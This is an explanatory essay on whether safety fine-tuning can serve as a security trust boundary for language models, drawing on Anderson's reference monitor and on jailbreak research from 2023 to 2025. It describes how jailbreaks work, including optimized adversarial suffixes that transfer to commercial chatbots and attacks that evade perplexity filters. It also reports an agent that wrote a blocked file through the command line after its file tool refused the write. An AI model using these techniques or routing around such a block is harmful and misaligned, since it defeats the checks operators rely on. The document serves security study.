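# Whether safety fine-tuning can serve as a reliable trust boundary for language models

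## What a trust boundary requires and what safety fine-tuning does

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants from these models. Before release, each model goes through safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, including rules about whose instructions count. Operators now also give these models access to email, files and command lines, where a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. In these systems, the model's refusal is sometimes used where other software would have a security check. Whether it can do that job when someone is trying to defeat it is a question about computer security as much as machine learning, and computer security has long-established terms for discussing it.

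A trust boundary is the point in a system where input from a less trusted party has to pass a check before it can have any effect. Microsoft's guide *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes it as a line between areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls that cross the line often need authentication, which verifies who is asking, and authorization, which checks whether they may have what they asked for.

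A bank's website illustrates a trust boundary. When a customer's browser requests an account statement, the bank's server can't trust what the browser sends, because the customer controls the browser and can alter anything in it. The server therefore looks up the login session and sends the statement only if the session belongs to the account's owner. It applies the same check however the request is worded.

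SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in its guidance on Java that whoever deploys an application must set the level of trust each component gets. A component can obey a policy about data crossing a boundary, but it cannot set that level for itself or any other component. Vendors also choose which of their protections they will defend as boundaries. Microsoft states in its servicing criteria for Windows that one group of limited administrators is not meant as a security boundary against full administrators. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* describes a similar decision about User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks before a program gets administrator rights. Microsoft stopped treating it as a boundary before release because an internal team had shown that nobody could defend it, but shipped it anyway because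 it still moved applications away from running with full rights. Safety fine-tuning could likewise turn out to be worth having even if it is not a trust boundary.

### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same computers, with people of different clearances logged in at once. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the findings of the panel it commissioned. Until then, security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. Anderson worried about the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and uses it to subvert the controls. That description fits a chatbot's attackers well, since they are very often customers.

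Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access by a user or program with a list of what that party may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. If the parties it governs can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
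- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof. The monitor is the security of the system, so unless people can establish that it works in every case, they have no basis for certifying anything.

The bank's check would fail the first requirement if a programmer left it out of one page, the second if customers could edit the table of account owners, and the third if the comparison were spread across so much code that nobody could tell what it did.

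Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole was far too large to verify as the monitor, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions. It was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in.

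AI developers use much the same method as those teams. It is called red-teaming, and in it people or programs test a system by trying to break it. Anderson thought the method a poor basis for trust. A team's success depends on who is on it, and repairing the flaws it finds does not show that no others remain. Every such team he knew of had found flaws, but if a team finds none, the security of the system is still unknown.

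The standard is strict but attainable. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, as evidence that a real system can meet the third requirement. The paper also shows how easily a modern system fails the first. Its experiments covered three coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. One of them, Gemini CLI, has a file tool that blocks writes outside the project folder. In all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The check worked each time the model used the file tool, but it did not cover the command line.

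### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Li and colleagues describe the resulting model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The model also learns chemistry, programming and the style of fraudulent emails, because all of these help with prediction. Pretraining does not mark any continuations as forbidden.

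Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People or other models write example conversations, and training raises the probability of each token in the example answers. Some examples show a harmful request followed by a refusal. After training on enough of these, the model tends to refuse similar requests, including many that are not in the examples.

Then comes reinforcement learning from preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as the raters would. If raters prefer refusals to harmful requests, refusals score higher. The developer then adjusts the chat model to raise the scores of its own answers. Recipes vary (some developers replace the human raters with a model that applies written rules), but the textbook objective is to choose the model $\pi$ that maximizes

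$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $D$, $y$ is an answer that the model produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The left-hand term is the expected reward, which pushes the model towards answers that raters like. The right-hand term is a penalty for how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of $\pi_0$, the model at the start of this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the model would learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly, and it could lose fluency and skill.

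Two features of this objective matter for security. First, both terms are averages over prompts from $D$. Attackers look for rare prompts on which the model behaves terribly, which barely affect an average, and for prompts unlike anything in $D$, which don't affect it at all.

The other shows up in the solution. If training reached the optimum exactly, which in practice it does not, the new model would be

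$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. It makes disliked answers rarer, but for any finite reward it never takes a possible answer down to zero.

Some invented numbers show what this means. Take a harmful request to which the starting model is equally likely to comply or refuse, and let the reward for refusing be higher by $5\beta$. After training, refusal is about 148 times as likely as compliance, and the model complies about 0.7% of the time. Now let an attacker reword the request so that the starting model would comply 99 times out of 100. With the very same gap in reward, the trained model complies about 40% of the time. The training worked equally hard in both cases, and the attacker simply began from a better place. (Deployed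 systems often discard very unlikely tokens when they generate text, which can make some answers unreachable from a given prompt. The attacker is free to try a different prompt.)

Safety fine-tuning therefore leaves the model's abilities in place and changes when the model uses them. How little retraining it takes to bring them out again became a research subject of its own. In a fine-tuned model, a large number of parameters together make refusal likely in circumstances resembling the training examples. The model contains no rule that an engineer can point to, like the line of code in the bank's server that compares two account holders.

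*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that whether an action is safe can depend on what the user intended and had authority to permit. If neither fact appears in the model's input, no training on input-output pairs can teach the model to respect them. At best, it can learn a surface feature that usually accompanies them. This argument is sound when those facts are missing from the input. A developer might add information about authority, for instance by labeling the source of each piece of text, but the model would then have to follow the labels even when an attacker's text urges otherwise.

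There is a related gap between what a model will write and what it will act on. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) observes that a model may refuse to write an attack when a user asks for one, yet process the same text when it arrives as input. The refusals are also inconsistent. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model cooperated with 95% of requests in one category of attack and refused 97% in another, which concerned stealing secrets. The paper concludes that safety training is "a useful heuristic, never a security boundary". This evidence is not enough to support "never", because the figures measure willingness to write attacks, not susceptibility to them, and the paper is also arguing for its own set of checks outside the model.

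### Three adversaries

People trying to defeat a trust boundary can be in quite different positions, and a defence that holds against one of them may be useless against another.

A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide something the developer has decided to withhold. The attacker is Anderson's malicious user, someone who is authorized to use the system. They see every reply, can rephrase a request as often as they like, and may open more accounts if the developer closes one.

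The model may read text written by someone who has no account. In an attack called prompt injection, this person plants instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for someone's assistant to open it. The victim is usually the user. The attack works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of tokens and, Li and colleagues argue, cannot reliably tell them apart. The planted instruction need not look harmful. It might ask the assistant to forward an email, which is acceptable unless the request comes from someone with no right to make it.

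The holder of the weights has a copy of the model's parameters, either because the developer published them (an open-weight model) or because someone stole them. The holder can retrain the model on different examples, so they don't need to find a prompt that gets around its safety training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists harmful fine-tuning, which works through malicious training data, separately from jailbreaks, which work through inputs. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers do some of this retraining without the weights.

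In a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish a black-box adversary, who controls user inputs and outside content, from a white-box adversary, who has access to the model's internals. This is a sensible division by technical access, but it puts users in the same category as people who write web pages. A developer can suspend a user's account but has no such control over a stranger's website.

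### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

Developers and testers usually report safety training as a rate: the model answered so many per cent of harmful requests. Mia and colleagues caution that a good rate on plain harmful requests does not imply robustness to requests that someone has designed to get through. Even a good rate against attacks, though, means less than it seems to. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

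$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that withstands 99% of attempts therefore fails, more often than not, against someone who tries a hundred times. Cutting $p$ by a factor of a hundred lowers the chance of a success in a hundred attempts to about 1%, but an attacker can restore the original odds by making a hundred times as many attempts. Needing that many may stop a person typing prompts by hand, but it is a small obstacle for a program that sends requests all night.

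The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A model that refused a request once will probably refuse the identical request again, so repeating it helps the attacker less than the table suggests. But competent attackers read each refusal, keep what came closest to working and change the rest, so $p$ rises as they go. They can practice on an open-weight model, where nobody counts their attempts, and then try the best candidates on the real target. An average $p$ may also hide a few topics or phrasings on which the model nearly always complies. Once someone posts one of these, the next person's first attempt has a much higher than one-in-a-hundred chance of success.

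A login is still a trust boundary even though a lucky guess can defeat it, because the defender knows $p$ from the design and knows that it will not rise. A random password of eight letters and digits, with capitals allowed, has about 218 trillion possible values. A hundred guesses therefore succeed with a probability below one in a trillion, and the attacker learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong. For a trained model, $p$ is an estimate based on whatever attacks the testers happened to try, and later attackers may have better ones.

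A low failure rate is still useful. Microsoft tells designers that security is not all or nothing, and that a measure that makes attacks harder or gives defenders time to notice them is much better than none. An attacker who needs a thousand attempts is easier to catch than one who needs a single attempt. But safety fine-tuning only delays the attacker. Detection depends on account monitoring or on classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. How much delay is enough depends on the harm. An operator can tolerate one rude reply in ten thousand, but perhaps not one leaked customer database.

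### Holding training to the standard

Li and colleagues apply Anderson's requirements to defences placed in the model's input, such as written rules and the instruction hierarchy, which is meant to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above a document's. They find that these defences fail all three requirements, because the model may not follow a rule, injected text can override it, and nobody can inspect the network well enough to verify its effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise holds that enforcement must come from a deterministic mechanism around the model, and uses the three requirements as a checklist for such mechanisms.

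Both are arguments from design. Li and colleagues set out to test where agents enforce their boundaries, not how often attacks succeed, and they excluded the properties of the model itself. Refusal training does partly fit Anderson's requirements. It is stored in the weights, which produce every answer, so unlike the check in Gemini CLI's file tool, it can't be bypassed by another route. It is still unclear whether the model refuses every input it should. A user who sends only text can't edit the parameters either, but someone who holds the weights can, and against that adversary the second requirement appears to fail even without an experiment. Verification looks hard whoever the adversary is, because a current model has billions of parameters that nobody wrote, and Anderson already despaired of verifying a few hundred thousand instructions written by people.

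Attackers have been able to test these first impressions since 2023. Their results bear on which of the three requirements training can meet, and against which adversary.

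## 2023: adversarial prompts defeat safety-trained chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after six months of work on its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's precautions, states that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a public set of prompts that tend to elicit abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4* web page attributed the 82% figure to internal evaluations.

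OpenAI trained its model to refuse harmful requests through preference training plus an extra source of reward. A GPT-4 classifier compared the model's answers with a written rubric and sorted them into categories, such as refusals in the desired style and answers containing disallowed content. The model earned the extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be safe. OpenAI also had people try to get around the model's rules and trained on the results. This made the model more robust, but OpenAI said it "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks.

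OpenAI also wrote in the system card that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while the abilities it learned in pretraining "remain latent", and it printed jailbreaks that worked on the version it was releasing. It advised developers to supplement training with other safeguards, such as monitoring and use policies. Nobody had systematically measured how well the 82% figure would hold up when users deliberately tried to get around the model's refusals.

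### Two explanations for jailbreaks

People had been sharing jailbreaks online since ChatGPT's release, most of them found by trial and error. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why such prompts work and used those explanations to design new jailbreaks.

Wei and colleagues called one failure mode of safety training competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker might add a harmless-looking condition about the form of the answer, chosen so that a refusal would hardly fit it. Training has rewarded the model for obeying such conditions, and pretraining makes an abrupt change of direction mid-answer unlikely. If those two pressures outweigh the training to refuse, the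 model complies. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, where the penalty for moving too far from the earlier model means developers trade safety against something else throughout training.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read a kind of text in which it was never trained to refuse. For example, GPT-4 had learned during pretraining to read a standard computer encoding that looks like a jumble of letters and digits, and it could follow instructions written that way. Its safety training probably included no examples in that encoding.

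To test their explanations, Wei and colleagues changed the detail thought to make each attack work. On a set of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with seven when told to begin its answer with an affirmative phrase, but only two when the phrase was neutral. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight requests, and the reversed rules worked on none. The numbers are small, and the attack on the opening never worked on Anthropic's Claude, but the GPT-4 results are consistent with the explanations.

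The encoding results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when both the request and the answer were encoded, but with only 9% when just the request was. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the request was encoded in both cases. Wei and colleagues suggest that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses, which is also how the attack on the response's opening works. One successful attack can therefore fit both explanations.

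The paper acknowledges that its evidence could only be indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' parameters and training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and the causes insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

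### How often the attacks worked

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had announced as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". They assumed the attacker was an ordinary user who could type into the chat but could not change the developer's instructions or earlier messages. Their first set of 32 requests included all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The developers had used similar material in their safety work, so the models should have been hard to attack with these requests. A larger set consisted of 317 requests that GPT-4 had written and that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had designed the attacks and collected the answers.

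| Share of harmful requests answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 requests, no attack | 3% | 0% |
| 32 requests, best single attack | 94% | 84% |
| 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |
| 317 requests, best single attack | 93% | 89% |
| 317 requests, at least one of three attacks | 96% | 99% |

The most effective attacks combined several simple ones. On GPT-4, none of the simple attacks in the best combination worked on more than half of the 32 requests, but the combination worked on 94% of them. A defender who learns to stop each simple attack separately still has to deal with the many ways of combining them.

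The rows for several attacks also show how far their failures were from independent. On the larger set, the three attacks failed on 7%, 14% and 14% of the requests to GPT-4. If those failures were independent, all three attacks would fail together on about 0.14% of requests, or less than one of the 317. They actually failed together on 4%, or about a dozen, so some requests were harder for every attack. On Claude, the two attacks that worked failed together on 1%, close to what independence predicts. On both models, a user who could try all three prompts would have succeeded with nearly every request.

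An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, even if its content was wrong. The rates therefore measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much the answers would have helped a criminal. Wei and colleagues had the impression that the answers were often accurate, but they did not grade them. A failure to refuse is still a failure of the trust boundary, even when the answer is useless.

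Wei and colleagues concluded from these results that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't read an encoded request can't detect that it is harmful, while the stronger model behind the filter can read and answer it. This example is convincing for filters that try to recognize harm, but a crude filter could instead reject everything it can't read, although it would also block some legitimate requests. Parity is also not enough by itself. When GPT-4 was responsible for refusing harmful requests, the safety mechanism was as capable as the model because they were the same system, yet GPT-4 failed to refuse encoded requests that it could read.

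### Automating the search

All of this still took human ingenuity. Later in July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, handed the work to a program. The program looks for a single string of text that a user can add to the end of almost any harmful request. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be a set of harmful requests, $t_i$ the opening words of an answer that complies with $x_i$, and $p_m$ the probability that model $m$ gives to a piece of text. The program then looks for the string $s$ that solves

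$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_m\big(t_i\mid x_i,s\big).$$

Each term is small when model $m$, given request $x_i$ followed by $s$, is likely to begin by complying. Summing over many requests favours a "universal" string, meaning one that works on all of them, and summing over several models makes the string less likely to depend on the quirks of any single model. The formula covers only the opening of the answer because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

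The search uses the models' internal workings, so Zou and colleagues ran it on open-weight models. They fitted one string to 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's own chat model. The best previous search method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2.

Then they took strings fitted to Vicuna and Guanaco, a similar open model, and tried them on commercial systems they could access only as customers. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each system answered.

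| System | Request alone | Best single string | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2's figures are not quite comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues took eight answers per prompt from it and counted a success if any of them complied. The first column shows that, without any attack, GPT-4 answered more of these requests than GPT-3.5 did, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's evaluation. The two teams used different requests and different graders, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 82% measured on OpenAI's prompts may not hold for a different set.

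One author also spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. This small amount of manual work made the attack more successful than using the program alone.

The transfer of adversarial prompts from open models to commercial ones mattered most for security, because it showed that attackers could develop prompts on a downloaded model, out of the developer's sight, and then use them successfully against a commercial one.

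### Why failed attacks had proved nothing

A month earlier, automated attacks on text had looked weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing search methods on three open models. Each method could choose 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model print a particular toxic phrase. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model, up to 61% on LLaMA, and at most 8% on Vicuna, the only one of the three with safety fine-tuning.

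Carlini and colleagues pointed out that this result could mean either that the fine-tuning worked or that the search methods were bad at searching. To distinguish between these explanations, they tested the methods on problems known to have a solution. They ran up to a million short token sequences at a time through GPT-2, each placed before a fixed piece of text. Occasionally, a sequence made the model produce a very rare next word. They then tested whether each search method could find any sequence that would produce that word.

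The better method solved 11.1% of the puzzles and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. A method that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't be used to determine whether a solution exists on Vicuna. The 8% was therefore not evidence of Vicuna's strength, though the results did not show that Vicuna was weak, because the puzzles involved harmless words and a model without safety training. The results gave numerical support to a complaint Anderson had made about red teams half a century earlier.

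Carlini and colleagues then turned to models that accept pictures as well as text. These models convert a picture into the same kind of internal numbers that they use for words. Pictures are much easier for an attacker to work with, because a program can adjust pixels in many tiny steps towards its goal, whereas it can change text only by swapping whole tokens. On all four open models the researchers tested, an adversarial picture made the model produce the toxic text every time. Two of the four were versions of MiniGPT-4, one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other only with instruction tuning. The pictures needed about the same amount of change for both, so the extra training gave no measurable protection.

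They could not run the test on GPT-4 because its picture input was not yet public. The test would have been useful because, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the version that accepts pictures went through the same training process as GPT-4. Their success measure was also crude, since a program only checked whether the toxic phrase appeared in the output, and in a few cases the model had printed the phrase and then retracted it.

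Still, the pictures showed that some internal inputs make a safety-trained model misbehave. It was uncertain whether typed text could produce any of those inputs, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that did. Zou and colleagues, a group that included Carlini and Nasr, confirmed this within weeks. In their experiment most similar to the earlier one, they made Vicuna print 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word.

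### Ten years of the same problem in image recognition

Image-recognition researchers had already encountered this problem. In 2013 and 2014 they began to publish adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network make mistakes. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the network gives it whatever label the attacker has picked. Carlini and colleagues summarize the decade that followed by saying that an adversarial example almost always exists for any trained network and any chosen behaviour. Image researchers also knew of universal examples, which work on many inputs, and transferable ones, which also work on other networks.

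Zou and colleagues reported that almost nobody used the best defences against adversarial images in practice, because they needed too much computation, made the network worse at ordinary images, and usually worked only against a narrowly defined kind of attack. They also wrote that detectors meant to spot adversarial images had "universally failed", because an attacker can optimize against the detector and the network together.

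How far this history applies to chatbots depends on the differences between the two cases, several of which favour the attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier must normally keep the change invisible, while a chatbot user can type anything. A fooled classifier makes a mistake, but a jailbroken chatbot uses an ability it really has, as Wei and colleagues stress. Other differences favour the defender, since text is harder to search than pixels and a company that runs its own chatbot can see who is sending what. Ten years of failed defences also do not prove that every defence must fail, though some researchers were already looking for such a proof.

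### Filtering out unnatural text

The strings that Zou and colleagues found looked mostly like gibberish, which suggested an easy remedy. A language model can measure how strange a text is by its perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

so it is low when each token is roughly what the model expected and high when the tokens keep surprising it. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above some threshold.

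*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter within two months, and it caught all of the optimized strings. The paper then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and changed the search to keep perplexity low as well. The new strings got past the filter almost every time, but meeting both goals was harder, and the attack's success rate fell. A stricter filter that checked the prompt in segments let only 20% through. But filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, and few companies could run a public chatbot that rejected so many legitimate requests.

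Opinion of perplexity filters stayed fairly favourable for a while. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, noted that as of late 2023 optimized attacks had difficulty evading them. It also credited the filters with a low false positive rate, which is hard to reconcile with one in ten, but added that they still needed testing against attacks designed to evade them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) ran such a test, and the defence did much worse. The filter separated the original strings from natural prompts perfectly, but strings designed to evade it had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, so any threshold that lets ordinary users through will also let those strings through.

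The filter also does little against attacks written in good English. Google's researchers tested one on emails with hidden instructions for Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they report that it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter takes little compute, so it is still useful for screening out the unreadable kind.

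### Patches

Developers could also fix each jailbreak once they learned of it. *GPT-4 Release*, a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions patches against future jailbreaks among OpenAI's precautions. Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication and expected the examples in their paper to stop working.

There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including a popular one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. The defense was too strong, since Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside one of these role plays. The training did not help against the other attacks, and at least one of them worked for each of the 32 harmful requests tested.

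In the Purple Problem experiments, a protective instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, enabled Llama 2 to withstand 86.3% of attacks that the researchers had prepared without it. When they searched for attacks again with the instruction in place, the figure fell almost to zero. Here too, the developer had blocked existing prompts but not the method of making new ones. OpenAI seems to have had the same problem. In a passage that the company must have added to the GPT-4 system card after the original release, OpenAI admits that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English, which is another example of mismatched generalization. Zou and colleagues asked whether developers could do better by running the search during training and teaching the model to refuse the prompts that the search found. This approach became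 its own research programme.

### Would larger models resist?

The most hopeful reply was that the problem would shrink as models improved. Zou and colleagues' own results give this some support. Their attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5, and hardly ever against Claude 2. They called this a notable trend and admitted that it was evidence, to some extent, against their expectation that attacks would keep succeeding.

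Wei and colleagues compared two OpenAI models and found mixed results. The success rate of the popular role-play attack fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4. The encoding attack's success rate rose from 3% to 34%, because GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded request and GPT-4 could. The complicated combinations of attacks also worked only on the more capable models. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. Wei and colleagues expected greater capability to keep making new attacks possible, and noted that GPT-4's successor might be able to read a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not yet read reliably. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of size, since GPT-4 had also had more safety training. That makes the result more discouraging, because more capability and more safety training together had changed which attacks worked without reducing the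 number of requests that an attacker could get answered.

Zou and colleagues doubted that Claude 2's 2.1% attack success rate, the year's best result for a defender, meant much. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and work on images had shown that attacks transfer much better between a network and its imitation than between unrelated networks. Strings fitted to Vicuna should therefore work better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Anthropic's chat website also appeared to screen messages before the model saw them. Even so, the researchers got a harmful answer out of Claude 2 when they added a preparatory step by hand. As a fairer test, they proposed training an open model on Claude's answers, fitting strings to that model and trying them on Claude. Without such a test, the 2.1% measured how well strings made for other models worked on Claude 2, not how well strings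 made for Claude 2 itself could work.

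## 2023 to 2025: mathematical arguments that training cannot close the gap

A failed attack, such as the strings that barely worked on Claude 2, does not rule out a better one, and better training might have stopped an attack that succeeded. From April 2023, several groups of researchers tried to resolve this uncertainty with proofs. They argued that a prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has only made rare, that no program can reliably recognize forbidden content by its meaning, and that a filter much weaker than the model it guards can miss harmful prompts. How much these proofs matter for deployed chatbots depends on whether their assumptions fit real models and attackers.

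### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

In the idealized formula for preference training, safety fine-tuning makes disliked answers rarer but never takes their probability to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what an attacker can do with the probability that is left. They describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

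$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $P_-$ is the component that behaves badly, $P_+$ is the component that behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before the model receives any input. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and one can think of $P_-$ as the model's imitation of the nastier ones.

The weights shift as the model processes the prompt. If the prompt contains text that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, the bad component becomes a likelier source of the text so far and gets more weight in what comes next. This update follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

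A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of 0.001, so its odds are 1 to 999, and each adversarial sentence multiplies those odds by $e$, or about 2.72. After $n$ sentences the odds are $e^n/999$. They are even when $n=\ln 999\approx 6.9$, so about seven sentences bring its weight to one half. If the developer trains the model further and lowers the starting weight to 0.000001, the attacker needs $\ln 999{,}999\approx 13.8$, or about 14 sentences.

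| Adversarial sentences | Bad component's weight, starting from 0.001 | Starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |

When the developer made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker had to write seven more sentences. Another thousandfold reduction would add another seven, so the number of extra sentences grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. By contrast, an attacker who only repeats independent attempts needs about a thousand times as many when the success rate falls a thousandfold.

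Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version. They score sentences on some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and they make two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Also, each further sentence drawn from it provides, on average, more than $\beta$ units of evidence against the good component, where one unit multiplies the odds by $e$. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is then a prompt of

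$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. Training escapes the theorem only if it makes $\alpha$ exactly zero.

Some common precautions make the attack require a longer prompt but do not prevent it. If the developer generates $n$ answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation adds a number of sentences roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single message.

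### Whether real models have such components

Nobody knows how to split a model into $P_-$ and $P_+$, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in for the bad component. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to display a bad trait, had the copy write text, and fed that text to the original. They tested two traits, a lack of agreeableness and opposition to immigration. As the prompt grew, the original model's predictions moved towards the copy's and its behaviour got worse. For agreeableness, the fitted curve predicted that a prompt of about three sentences would be needed, similar to the length that worked in practice. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

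Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and from 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the theorem's formula gives prompt lengths of roughly one to seven sentences for these values. When $\beta$ is 20, a single sentence multiplies the odds by almost 500 million, so even an extremely small $\alpha$ gives little protection.

They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would help an attacker select it. A fivefold rise in $\beta$ would cancel the benefit of cutting a behaviour's weight from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. The measurements came from stand-ins and covered two traits, so the conjecture needs more investigation before it can be applied to training in general.

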